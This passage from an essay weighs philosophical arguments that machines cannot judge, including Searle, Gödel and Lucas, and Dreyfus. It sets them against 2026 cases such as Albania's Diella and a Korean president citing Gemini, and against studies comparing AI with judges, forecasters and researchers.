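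Some of the support for this is dated. Abiri repeats Stader's observation that Delphi called it wrong to kill a tyrant but okay to kill a "Tyrant" with a capital T. Current models are much more consistent. The example is also about reliability, and a machine could give excellent answers without belonging to anyone's community. Post's comparison is stronger, though training a model towards written principles is not quite the same as taking a poll.

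Judges from elsewhere also pose a problem for the argument. For decades after Jamaica became independent, its final appeals went to the Privy Council in London, whose judges mostly lived in Britain and would never feel the effects of their rulings. Jamaican courts treated those rulings as binding. But many Jamaicans objected to the arrangement, for roughly Abiri's reason. Membership seems to matter a good deal to whether people accept a decision-maker, but decisions can have legal force without it.

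Abiri mostly uses "legitimacy" for the widespread belief that those in power exercise it rightfully. Surveys can measure this belief, and it could change. If most people came to accept rulings by machine, the machines would be legitimate in this sense, and critics would have to explain why people were wrong to accept them. Abiri's remedy also softens the conclusion. Citizens would draft a constitution for AI through hearings and assemblies, and developers would have to use it in training every frontier model in that country. The models still wouldn't be members of the community, but statutes aren't either, and people accept those because of how they were made.

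### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to Diella, software that had started as a chatbot helping people use the government's online services. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) reports that Rama put it in charge of intervening in public procurement, where corruption was a recurring problem, and that parliament approved the government on 18 September. In a recorded speech to parliament, Diella's avatar, wearing traditional dress, said it had no personal ambitions or interests and promised decisions free of prejudice and favouritism.

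Arendt also thought that people have to set aside private interests before they can judge. But for her this was only a preparation for considering other people's standpoints, which nobody claimed Diella would do. An official may not need to consider them when awarding a contract to the cheapest bidder who meets the specification, but does need to when choosing between a road and a clinic before the tender.

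Diella does not seem to have decided anything yet. ABC Color reports that after a year, journalists at the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network still could not establish what it did in tenders. The head of the procurement agency told them that the project was "still in development" and that the technical specifications were barely finished. Meanwhile, the agency that built and runs Diella was under investigation by prosecutors over rigged tenders, and its director was under house arrest. Nothing indicates that anyone used Diella itself for the alleged fraud.

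Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that mentioned Diella. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), it found that the decrees addressed only the prime minister and laid down no general rules, so it could not review them as the members had asked. It also found that Diella was a platform without legal personality or the capacity to act independently, and that the decrees had not made it a member of the government. The court added that technology cannot create, transfer or replace the powers that the constitution gives to officials, and that responsibility stays with the official who holds those powers. Two judges dissented and would have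 struck the provisions down (*Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale*, 2026).

The members of parliament argued that the president had exceeded his powers and that Diella did not meet the requirements for a minister. Other critics wanted a named person to answer for Diella's decisions. None of these objections was about judgement. The court's reasoning would also apply to a machine with flawless judgement, since such a machine would still hold no office.

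In November 2026 Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, for a range of procurement processes. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* quotes his assurance that losing bidders will be able to check every page of the process by hand. That is closer to what Herzog recommends than to a minister who decides.

### "I asked Gemini"

In October 2026, South Korea had an argument about advice from a chatbot. The country had just replaced its prosecution office with two new bodies, a Serious Crimes Investigation Agency and a Prosecution Service. The heads of investigative bodies customarily stayed away from Cabinet meetings, but President Lee Jae Myung wanted them to attend, and the head of the investigation agency did so on 20 October. Opponents said this would damage the agency's independence, since it might one day have to investigate the president. The next day Lee posted a long answer on X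 under the heading "I asked Gemini", referring to Google's chatbot.

The opposition promptly asked Gemini too. The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (2026) reports that one politician asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the agency's neutrality and received a warning that it might. Another said Gemini's answer was that regular attendance was inappropriate. A third accused the president of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". His office replied that he had only checked facts about the law and had not asked an AI how to govern.

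Part of the posted text states law that can be checked. 聯合新聞網's *李在明稱「我問過Gemini」作施政答辯* (2026), from Taiwan, reproduces the text in full, including the articles that put central agencies under the president's supervision and let certain agency heads attend Cabinet and speak. But the text also offers opinions, calling the opposing view sophistry and attendance a fitting expression of responsible politics. The law may permit the head of the agency to attend even if attending is unwise, so the president and his opponents could both be right. Somebody then has to weigh a president's need to supervise against the public's need to trust an investigator, and Arendt wanted representative thinking for that sort of question.

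Gemini could have laid out both sides for anyone who asked. The politicians instead published answers that supported what they already thought, so each got only his own standpoint from a tool that could describe many. The episode is also weak evidence against the argument from new beginnings, because a system trained on the past produced a defence of breaking with custom. But Gemini didn't decide on that break or begin it. President Lee had been calling for attendance since January, and the meeting had already taken place when he posted.

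Several objections did appeal to judgement, though mostly to the president's. One opposition leader asked why the country should not just replace the president with Gemini if he was going to govern by asking it. *Tổng thống Hàn Quốc bị phê phán vì “lạm dụng AI”*, from Vietnam's state broadcaster VOV, reports that critics asked why he listened to AI instead of the people, which is close to Arendt's concern. It also cites experts who warned that leaders might give up their own decision-making and responsibility without noticing. Another politician relied on a chatbot's authority to argue that chatbots have none. He asked Gemini whether it should be president, and according to the Turkish report *Güney Kore'de muhalefet, Devlet Başkanı Lee'nin Gemini'ye danışmasını eleştirdi*, it answered that AI could not replace government or take decisions that require responsibility.

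The worry about leaders who stop deciding for themselves doesn't depend on whether machines can judge. A president who consulted an excellent human adviser every evening and always agreed would also have stopped deciding. The Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions* points out that technology companies call human judgement essential without mentioning that AI can sway it. When a Korean journalist asked about President Lee's case, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson recommended checking any sources a chatbot names, since its answer may not have come from them. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (2026) she adds that when she uses such systems for something difficult, she tries several independent models, preferably from different countries, much as she would ask several people from different fields. Doing the same would have given Lee more standpoints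 to consider.

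## Is the difference one of kind, or of present technology?

Gemini gave Korean politicians different advice depending on how they worded the question. A critic of delegation could treat this as a fault of one chatbot in 2026, or as a sign that no machine has views of its own. Only the second explanation implies that better technology wouldn't fix the problem, and people who say that machines cannot judge don't always choose between the two.

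### Four strengths of the claim

"Machines cannot judge" can mean any of the following, from the strongest claim to the weakest:

1. No artefact could judge.
2. No digital computer could judge.
3. No system built by current methods could judge.
4. No existing system judges.

Anyone who accepts one of these claims must also accept the ones below it, but evidence for a weak claim does little to support a stronger one. For example, we could learn something about existing systems from a thousand foolish decisions by today's language models, but almost nothing about what a digital computer could ever do.

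Accounts of judgement differ in which claim they depend on. The encyclical depends on the claim about all artefacts, because in Catholic teaching conscience belongs to the human person. The argument from natality also depends on it, because artefacts are not born, and a Kantian who thinks freedom cannot come from nature needs it too. Weizenbaum wrote about computers, but his reason, that they do not enter human life as a child does, would apply to any artefact not raised in a family. Purves and colleagues wanted objections to autonomous weapons that would hold however much the technology improved, so they need at least the claim about digital computers. Véliz also needs that claim if she wants to exclude future machines, since a computer that could suffer would meet one of her main conditions.

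Smith's objection to AI "as currently conceived" is about current methods. Someone who means judgement only in the basic sense has to look at what existing systems do. Abiri's argument doesn't fit either category, because whether a machine belongs to a community depends on the community as well as on how engineers built the machine.

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) sort fourteen objections to digital consciousness by whether each would leave it possible, make it unlikely or rule it out. They disagree among themselves about which objections have merit. The objections bear on judgement only if judgement requires consciousness, but most arguments for a difference in kind appear on their list.

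### Symbols without meaning

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher Searle (1980) responded to software from Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Readers infer that he didn't eat it, and the software could give the same answer. Some researchers said that it therefore understood the story.

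Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He follows the rules, which identify symbols only by shape, to choose which symbols to send out in response to those that come in. People outside call the incoming symbols stories and questions, and the outgoing ones answers. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but Searle understands none of them. He is doing what a computer does, so he concludes that no computer understands anything merely by running a program.

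Suppose a Chinese translation of the note about Ada's call goes into the room, and a decision with sensible reasons comes out. The man inside doesn't know that the symbols concern a person, let alone one who can't pay for electricity. If nothing else in the room knows this either, it seems wrong to say that anyone has judged her case.

Searle's conclusion is narrower than many people who cite him assume. He denied only that running the right program is enough for thinking. He thought that machines can think, because human beings are machines of a kind, and he allowed that an artefact could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, perhaps with a different chemistry. His argument therefore supports the claim about digital computers, as long as any thinking they did would have to come from their programs alone, but not the claim about all artefacts.

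The usual reply to Searle's Chinese room is that the man in the room is only one part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* credits a better version of the reply to several philosophers, including David Cole. If someone asks the room in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast, the answers will express opinions and memories that Searle does not have. So if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to somebody other than Searle, and his failure to understand Chinese is no evidence against it. John Haugeland, who complained that computers don't give a damn, made much the same point when he said that Searle is just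 the implementer.

This reply shows that Searle looked for understanding in the wrong place, though not that the room understands anything. He is left relying on the intuition that shuffling symbols could never produce meaning, which comes from picturing a man with a book. A language model with a hundred billion parameters needs roughly two hundred billion steps of arithmetic to produce each word or part of a word, which would take the man more than six thousand years at one step a second. Few people have reliable intuitions about a process like that. Paul and Patricia Churchland made a similar objection by imagining someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot be electromagnetic.

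Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* argues that large language models fatally undermine Searle's Chinese room argument. Their performance alone cannot do this, because Searle already assumed perfect performance. But they do make his rule book a less convincing picture of a program, since nobody wrote rules for them to match questions with answers.

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, apply a similar view of meaning to moral decisions. They argue that the label "cat" on a picture gives a machine no knowledge of real cats, and that programmers and users supply whatever meaning its symbols have. They conclude that machines cannot make ethical decisions, but not that machines must be kept out of situations where ethics matters. They imagine a coffee machine that serves young men but never old women. The machine has no concept of age or sex, but people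 would still be right to call the result discriminatory. Their remedy is to build in limits that minimise harm, which they propose for driverless cars facing an unavoidable collision. They accept step 2 of the argument from judgement, that machines lack judgement, and still design a machine that chooses whom to protect.

### Gödel's theorem and the proofs of 2026

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent system capable of simple arithmetic, a sentence G that in effect states that the system cannot prove G. If the system did prove G, it could also prove that G is provable, and so would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, which is what G states, so G is true.

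The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem separates minds from machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument in two books. A computer that proves theorems amounts to a formal system, so there is a statement, G, that it cannot prove. A mathematician who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true. She can do this for any computer, so no computer can be a complete model of her mind. If the argument worked, it would support the claim about digital computers. Penrose suspected that the brain relies on physics that no computer can simulate, but another kind of machine might in principle use that physics too.

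Lucas applied the theorem to "any machine which is consistent and capable of doing simple arithmetic", as quoted in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025). The consistency condition is a problem for his argument, because Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if the system is consistent. To assert G itself, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. She may be confident of this for ordinary arithmetic, but she would have no way of knowing it for a program complicated enough to model her own brain.

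Computers can prove the conditional too. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) traces efforts to verify Gödel's theorems with proof-checking software back to 1986. The mathematician and the machine are therefore in the same position, since both can prove the conditional but neither can prove that a sufficiently complicated system is consistent.

Turing (1950) answered a version of the argument before Lucas made it. He granted that every machine has questions it cannot answer, but pointed out that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits. He added that a person who finds a question one machine gets wrong has beaten only that machine, and another might be cleverer. Most logicians who have examined the argument also reject it. *Gödel’s incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) summarises Stanisław Krajewski's case that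 the conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem alone, and Wrigley, in *Gödel and the nature of the mind*, says the same of Penrose's argument.

*Provability of Consistency* (2026) goes further than earlier objections. It contends that arithmetic can verify its own consistency in the sense that mattered to the mathematician David Hilbert, which concerns the derivations people actually write down in the system. On this view, the sentence Gödel showed to be unprovable is stronger than consistency requires, so machines never had the limitation Lucas attributed to them.

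In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), its main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

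This does not refute Lucas. The proof sits inside one formal system, and Gödel gave no reason to think that such a system couldn't prove the Riemann hypothesis. The system still cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, G. The same is true of the year's other machine-checked proofs.

The proof does count against a looser belief that made Lucas's argument attractive, that people have mathematical insight while computers only follow steps mechanically. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge said Claude often "outpaced" him, and that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said no human yet fully understands the proof. Lucas imagined a person seeing a truth that the machine cannot reach, but here people accepted a proof because machines had checked it, and they are still trying to understand why it works.

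The objection that Claude found the proof without understanding it may be right, but it needs an account of mathematical understanding. According to Boston Review, the philosophers who have recently tried to give one all disagree.

The Indian Express editorial *Gödel and the logical limits of AI* raises the possibility that Gödel's theorems might also stop AI from being a perfect guide to decisions. It grants that language models run on probability and statistics, but points out that these are formal systems too. However, the theorems limit what a consistent system can prove, and a language model's answers are not proofs. The model can contradict itself, and it can assert the Gödel sentence G as easily as a person can. Ada's case doesn't depend on such sentences either, since seeing that they are true would not help an official judge whether an electricity bill excuses a missed interview.

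The proofs of 2026 are weak evidence about Ada's case for a similar reason. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability that produced them doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects, so that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Dreyfus on skill

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT and later at Berkeley, began attacking AI research in the 1960s, when programs worked by applying explicit rules to symbols. He distinguished knowing *that* something is so from knowing *how* to do something. People reason step by step when a problem is unfamiliar, but they usually recognise a face or find the right thing to say to a grieving friend without such reasoning. Experts work this way much of the time. After handling thousands of files, a benefits official may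 see at once that Ada's case differs from Jeremy's and work out the reasons afterwards.

Dreyfus thought this kind of skill depends on a background of bodily habits, goals and culture, which lets us see what is worth noticing. He argued that nobody could write this background down as a list of facts, because each fact would need more background to show when it was relevant. Kant described a similar regress, but Dreyfus also explained how people escape it.

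Hubert Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his day, and in 2007 he said, "I figure I won and it's over". But the researchers who gave up on explicit rules turned increasingly to neural networks, which learn from examples. Dreyfus had objected that human skill doesn't consist of following explicit rules, and it is fair to say the same of how neural networks work.

Dreyfus anticipated this and changed his argument. In the 1992 edition of his main book, he held that a network would generalise as we do only if it shared our needs and had a body like ours. Language models are a problem for this version because they have no bodies, yet their answers usually allow the wheelchair into the park and exclude the helicopter. People with bodies seem to have written enough down for a model to recover much of the background from text.

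His view holds up better when the relevant facts are never written down. A social worker who visits a family may notice that the flat is freezing, or that a child goes quiet when a certain adult comes in. A model that works from her written report can use only what she thought to record. This limit applies to systems without senses or practice in the physical world, so it is at most a limit of current methods, and robots may reduce it. It also has little bearing on Ada's sanction, because the official who decides it never meets her.

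### Living things and chaos

*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, gives the claim about digital computers a mathematical basis. Campero and colleagues summarise the argument as it applies to consciousness: the brain, the body and their surroundings form a chaotic system, in which tiny differences grow into large ones, whereas engineers design digital computers to suppress such effects. A computer can also only approximate the equations that describe such a system, and for some differential equations mathematicians have proved that no digital computer can compute the exact solution.

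Even if all of this is true of the official's brain, a machine wouldn't have to reproduce the exact course of any one brain to judge well. A digital copy would soon drift from the original because the computer rounds its numbers. But the official's own brain would also have taken a different path if the room had been slightly warmer, and he would presumably still have excused Ada. If his decision did depend on the temperature, nobody would call it good judgement.

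Turing made the same point about analogue machines, which calculate with continuous quantities such as voltages. Such a machine might give the value of pi as 3.14 one time and 3.13 another. A digital computer couldn't predict which answer the analogue machine would give, but it could choose at random among similar values with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two apart.

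Landgrebe and Smith would have a stronger case if they could name something people do when judging that no approximation could achieve. Their book, which came out a few months before ChatGPT, includes a chapter on why machines will not master human language.

Other biological arguments are more cautious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks consciousness may belong only to living things, because it arises from the body's constant work of keeping itself alive. The philosopher Evan Thompson connects mind with the way organisms produce and maintain their own parts. Campero and colleagues class Seth's view as a reason to think digital consciousness unlikely, and they take Thompson's to leave the possibility open. Neither view rules out consciousness in every artefact, since engineers might one day build something that maintains itself as a cell does. To conclude from either view that machines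 lack judgement, one would also have to show that deciding a case well requires consciousness or life.

### "A machine will never do X"

Turing listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including being kind, telling right from wrong, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new. He noticed that people seldom gave reasons for these claims, and he suspected that they were generalising from the thousands of machines they had seen. Most of those machines were ugly and each was good for one narrow purpose, so people assumed that all machines must be like that. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

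The comparison still fits much writing about algorithms, including Véliz's remark about persuading them. But Turing's diagnosis refutes only people who infer the limits of machines from past ones. Searle didn't argue that way, and neither does a theologian who denies machines a conscience. People can also generalise too quickly in the other direction, by assuming that machines will acquire judgement because they have acquired so many other abilities. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his own view.

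Turing also addressed the argument that people are not machines because no set of rules covers everything they do. He agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every event, such as a red and a green traffic light coming on together. But he replied that the lack of a complete rule book for drivers is no evidence that their bodies don't obey laws of nature.

### Replacing a judge's neurons

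Functionalists offer the positive argument that Turing lacked. They hold that a state counts as a belief or a pain because of its causes, its interactions with other states, and the behaviour it leads to, just as anything that holds a door open can serve as a doorstop. If judgement likewise depends on how a system is organised, a system made of silicon could have it as well as one made of nerve cells.

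Suppose a tribunal judge has a disease that kills neurons, and surgeons replace each dying one with a chip that responds to its neighbours exactly as the old cell did. She keeps hearing appeals. After some years she has no living neurons left, but her decisions and her reasons are the same as they would have been had she stayed healthy. Someone who thinks that no digital device could judge has to say when she stopped judging. It would be odd if one particular chip made the difference. If her judgement faded gradually, that changed nothing she said, including her answers when friends asked how she felt.

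The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn described such a case in reply to Searle in 1980. He suggested that, on Searle's view, the patient would keep talking as before but eventually stop meaning anything by it. Searle could accept that consequence, but few people would be comfortable applying it to the judge.

The philosopher Rosa Cao objects that nobody could replace neurons with silicon in this way. Real neurons respond to many chemicals, in ways that depend on their history, and they constantly rebuild their own connections. A device that did all this might have to be very like a neuron. Campero and colleagues stress that Cao thinks the laws of nature rule out the replacement, and not only that it would be difficult in practice. If she is right, we cannot learn much about silicon from the example, because it assumes that silicon can do something it cannot.

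Functionalism also has awkward consequences. Ned Block imagined the whole population of China telephoning one another in the same pattern as neurons firing in a brain that is in pain. A functionalist seems committed to saying that the country as a whole would then be in pain, which many people find absurd.

Even if the example of the judge succeeds, it concerns a machine organised like a human brain, and language models are organised nothing like one. A functionalist can therefore reject the claims about all artefacts and all digital computers and still agree with Smith that current methods won't produce judgement.

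### A dilemma about the definition

To show that machines lack judgement, a critic has to say what would count as having it. If she defines it by performance, as reliably deciding what hard cases require and giving sound reasons, researchers can test machines for it. The gap between machines and people may close, and may already have closed for some kinds of case.

Suppose instead that she defines judgement by inner experience, so that a judge must feel the weight of a decision or consciously grasp its meaning. A machine's good performance could not then refute her, but there is no agreed test for such experience. She would also need a separate argument that it improves decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related difficulty for Searle, who tied understanding to consciousness. If a creature without consciousness could behave exactly as we do, natural selection could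 not have favoured conscious understanding over the imitation, because predators and mates would have treated the two alike. A claimant would likewise respond in the same way to a conscious judge and a machine that behaved identically. If experience does change how people decide, however, its absence should make a detectable difference to a machine's decisions, which researchers can look for.

The critic could take a position between these definitions and define judgement by how a system gets its answers. Two programs can sort the same list by different methods, and two officials can reach the same decision by different reasoning. A vast table with a stored answer for every possible file would not count as judging, even if every answer were right. A system might count if it picked out the disconnection letter, weighed it against Ada's record and would have decided differently without it.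 Researchers can investigate this too, by changing the file or examining the system's internal workings. But this definition makes the gap depend on how engineers build the system, which they can change.

Defenders of the argument from judgement often reply that it does not depend on how well machines perform. Searle gave a version of this answer to critics who said that we credit other people with understanding only because of how they behave. He wrote that the issue was what we attribute to others when we say they have mental states, not how we know they have them. Similarly, a student who has spent four years on a thesis might learn that her examiner never opened it and that a program gave it the mark he would have given. She could accept that the mark was correct and still feel cheated, because the university had promised that someone would read her work.

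The reply is coherent, and no future model could overturn it by scoring well. But the defender can no longer use Gemini's shifting answers or a wrongly sanctioned claimant as evidence, because a machine that never made such mistakes would fail her standard just as badly. The defender also has to show that Ada was promised something like the student's reader. Ada missed an appointment and wants her money back, and it isn't obvious that she cares whether anyone had an experience while deciding to return it.

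## How machines and people perform on tasks that call for judgement

Researchers have compared machines with people on several tasks that no rule settles. These comparisons test judgement in the basic sense and leave out most of what philosophers have added to it. The results are easiest to interpret for predictions, because later events show who was right, and harder to interpret when the only check on a decision is another person's opinion.

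### The formula and the broken leg

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting how people will behave. A psychologist or parole officer can study a case and form an opinion, or a clerk can enter the recorded facts into a formula fitted to past cases. Meehl found about twenty studies that had used both to predict outcomes such as success in training or a return to crime. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all but one.

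Meehl also explained when a person should predict better than a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would drop the 90 per cent estimate, even without having studied cinema attendance, because someone who has just broken his leg is unlikely to go out. Broken legs are so rare that the hundreds of cases used to build the formula may not have included one, so it doesn't account for them.

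Ada's disconnection letter is a broken leg in this sense, since a score fitted to attendance records would have no field for it.

If exceptions that a formula misses were common and experts reliably spotted them, experts should outperform formulas more often than they do. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Many of the comparisons showed little difference, but experts did substantially better in only 6 to 16 per cent of them, depending on the analysis. One reason is that people who are free to override a formula often see exceptions where there are none.

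The example also depends on the formula having a fixed list of inputs. A language model given the doctor's remark will predict that the professor stays at home, even without a predefined input for broken legs. Meehl's example is therefore a good argument against letting a simple score decide Ada's case, but it does little to distinguish people from machines in general, because both need to be told about the leg.

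### Bail in New York

The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared a model with judges in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), using records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law at the time required judges to base pretrial release decisions only on the risk that the defendant would not return to court. The model estimated that risk from facts such as the charge, the defendant's age and any earlier failures to appear.

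It is difficult to compare judges fairly with a model because nobody can know whether a defendant who was jailed would have returned to court. Kleinberg and colleagues got round this by relying on two facts: some judges are more lenient than others, and cases are assigned to judges largely by chance. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, since those outcomes were known, and used the model to select the riskiest for jail until the share jailed matched a stricter judge's. The model's selections prevented more missed court dates than the stricter judges' decisions did. In a simulation of the whole system, using the model could reduce missed court dates by up to 25 per cent without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 42 per cent without increasing missed dates.

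Judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and more than half of those released then failed to appear. Kleinberg and colleagues also built a second model that only predicted what judges would usually do with a defendant of a given description. Its choices were better than the judges' own. The judges could see things in the courtroom that the records left out, such as how a defendant behaved, but on average this extra information seems to have made their decisions worse.

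The judges might have had aims other than preventing missed court dates. A judge may release a risky defendant because he has a job to keep or a child to look after. That is a choice about what matters, but it would be counted as an error in a model of missed court dates. Ashesh Rambachan allowed for this possibility in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024) and estimated from New York data that at least 20 per cent of judges still made systematic mistakes about who would fail to appear. This finding is more cautious than the original one but supports the same conclusion.

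Since January 2020, New York law has barred money bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, so many defendants whom the model would have sorted by risk now go home regardless. A model could have been used to estimate how many more people would miss their court dates, but the records could not have shown whether keeping people out of jail before trial justified those absences. The bail study tests one part of a judge's decision, predicting risk, and the model was clearly better at that part.

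### Forecasting contests

A bail model has hundreds of thousands of similar cases to learn from. Contests in forecasting world events come closer to what people usually mean by a judgement call. Forecasters might be asked whether a company will sell its shares to the public by March. With no formula to give them the answer, they have to decide which past cases resemble this one and how much weight to give a rumour.

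Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly sets a team of its ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won the latest round by an average of 0.26 points per question. This gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had won by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

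The professionals still did better as individuals. Four of the ten beat every bot, although professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Choosing the right bots also mattered a lot, since a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by about 12 points. Failing to find a difference also doesn't prove that none exists. But people who cited these contests in 2025 as evidence that machines lack this kind of judgement would now need different evidence.

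ForecastBench produced a similar result when it compared AI systems with superforecasters, who are people with an exceptional record of prediction. Its organisers concluded in the summer of 2026 that the best systems had probably caught up (Forecasting Research Institute, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. One interesting objection draws on a question about the US Federal Reserve, where superforecasters barely changed their forecasts in response to dramatic news and turned out to be right. The company argues that an AI system that relies on market prices has to change its forecast whenever the market moves. It also points to the large margins by which Metaculus's professionals used to win, but those margins had disappeared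 by 2026.

On some ForecastBench questions, the forecaster sees the current prediction market price. According to *The copier line* (2026), 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark scored worse than the price they had seen, and none demonstrably beat it. A bot could therefore do respectably by copying the price, which reflects the judgement of everyone who has placed a bet, so part of a good score may come from other people's judgement. This doesn't make the bots worse than superforecasters, who have not demonstrably beaten the price either.

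These contests measure judgement about what will happen, but not about what anyone should do in response.

### Which research is worth doing

Scientists need to judge which ideas are worth months of work, an ability they often call taste. Current models have produced celebrated proofs, but the evidence from 2026 on how well they judge ideas is mixed, partly because researchers have measured different things and called them all taste.

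*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored each proposal from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

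Before these discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time. Afterwards, agreement rose to 68 per cent, counting only scores that the researchers felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. For the 92 remaining pairs, they estimate that another researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60 per cent of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about plus or minus ten percentage points, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

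Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

There are some reasons to doubt that the test reveals a deep incapacity. Fable 5 reached 69 per cent on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models gave too much weight to how closely each proposal answered it, and perhaps too little to the proposal's quality. It seems developers could correct this with training. A reader of *TASTE* also objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time and resources to form a considered opinion.

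Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, cite analyses that put AI above a human expert baseline in "experimental research taste". They also compared models' work with the published research of James Snyder, the political scientist who was Hall's doctoral advisor. The newest models designed better studies than Snyder's but mostly failed to pick better questions.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave AI agents the literature of four fields of computer science up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals from them, and compared these with the papers that researchers in those fields published in 2026. The agents were fairly good at finding the topics that people would work on, but much worse at turning a topic into the concrete approaches that people chose. This is evidence against a neat division in which machines are good at methods and people are good at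 knowing what to ask.

The two results may not conflict, because a study can be well designed without being the one that the field pursues. Resembling the next year's papers is also an odd goal for original work, since an agent would lose marks for a brilliant idea that nobody else had thought of. *IdeaTaste* addresses this problem by having experts rate proposals without knowing their source. The experts gave the lowest marks to AI ideas that no human paper shared, so most of the unusual ideas were apparently weak.

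Anthropic's own report on its newest model, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". In exercises with teams of scientists, the model cited only loosely relevant papers and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Both faults also appear in grant applications written by people.

Experts' ratings don't settle whether an idea is good either, because people often change their minds once somebody has tried it. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) therefore uses recorded outcomes. In its test, a model looks at points in a long task where an AI agent could have taken either of two options, and picks the better one. Its answer is then checked against what happened. After training on such choices, a model gave advice that raised another agent's success rate from 14.6 to 33.7 per cent. So machines seem able to learn this kind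 of taste, at least where somebody can try both options and compare the results.

### Federal judges and a formalist machine

Nobody can try both options in a court case, but the law does provide a standard. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) used it to compare OpenAI's GPT-4o with 31 US federal judges who had taken part in an earlier experiment. GPT-4o and the judges all decided the same simulated appeal. It came from a real case at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Posner and Saran had Claude write and then lightly edited.

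The experiment used four versions of the appeal, which varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Under the law, precedent should affect the outcome and sympathy for the defendant should not. GPT-4o's decisions followed precedent closely and were unaffected by how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while the judges were generally swayed by sympathy and little influenced by precedent. Posner and Saran tried several ways of instructing GPT-4o to decide more like a human judge, but none worked.

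In a second comparison, *Silicon Formalism* (2026) gave GPT-5 a lawsuit over a car accident in which the court had to decide which state's law applied. An earlier experiment had put the case to 61 federal judges, who reached the legally correct answer 52 per cent of the time. GPT-5 reached it every time. A single accident case is little evidence about the rest of the law, and working from written materials suits a language model better than a courtroom would. The judges also had less than an hour, but 52 per cent is still a poor result on a question that has a correct answer.

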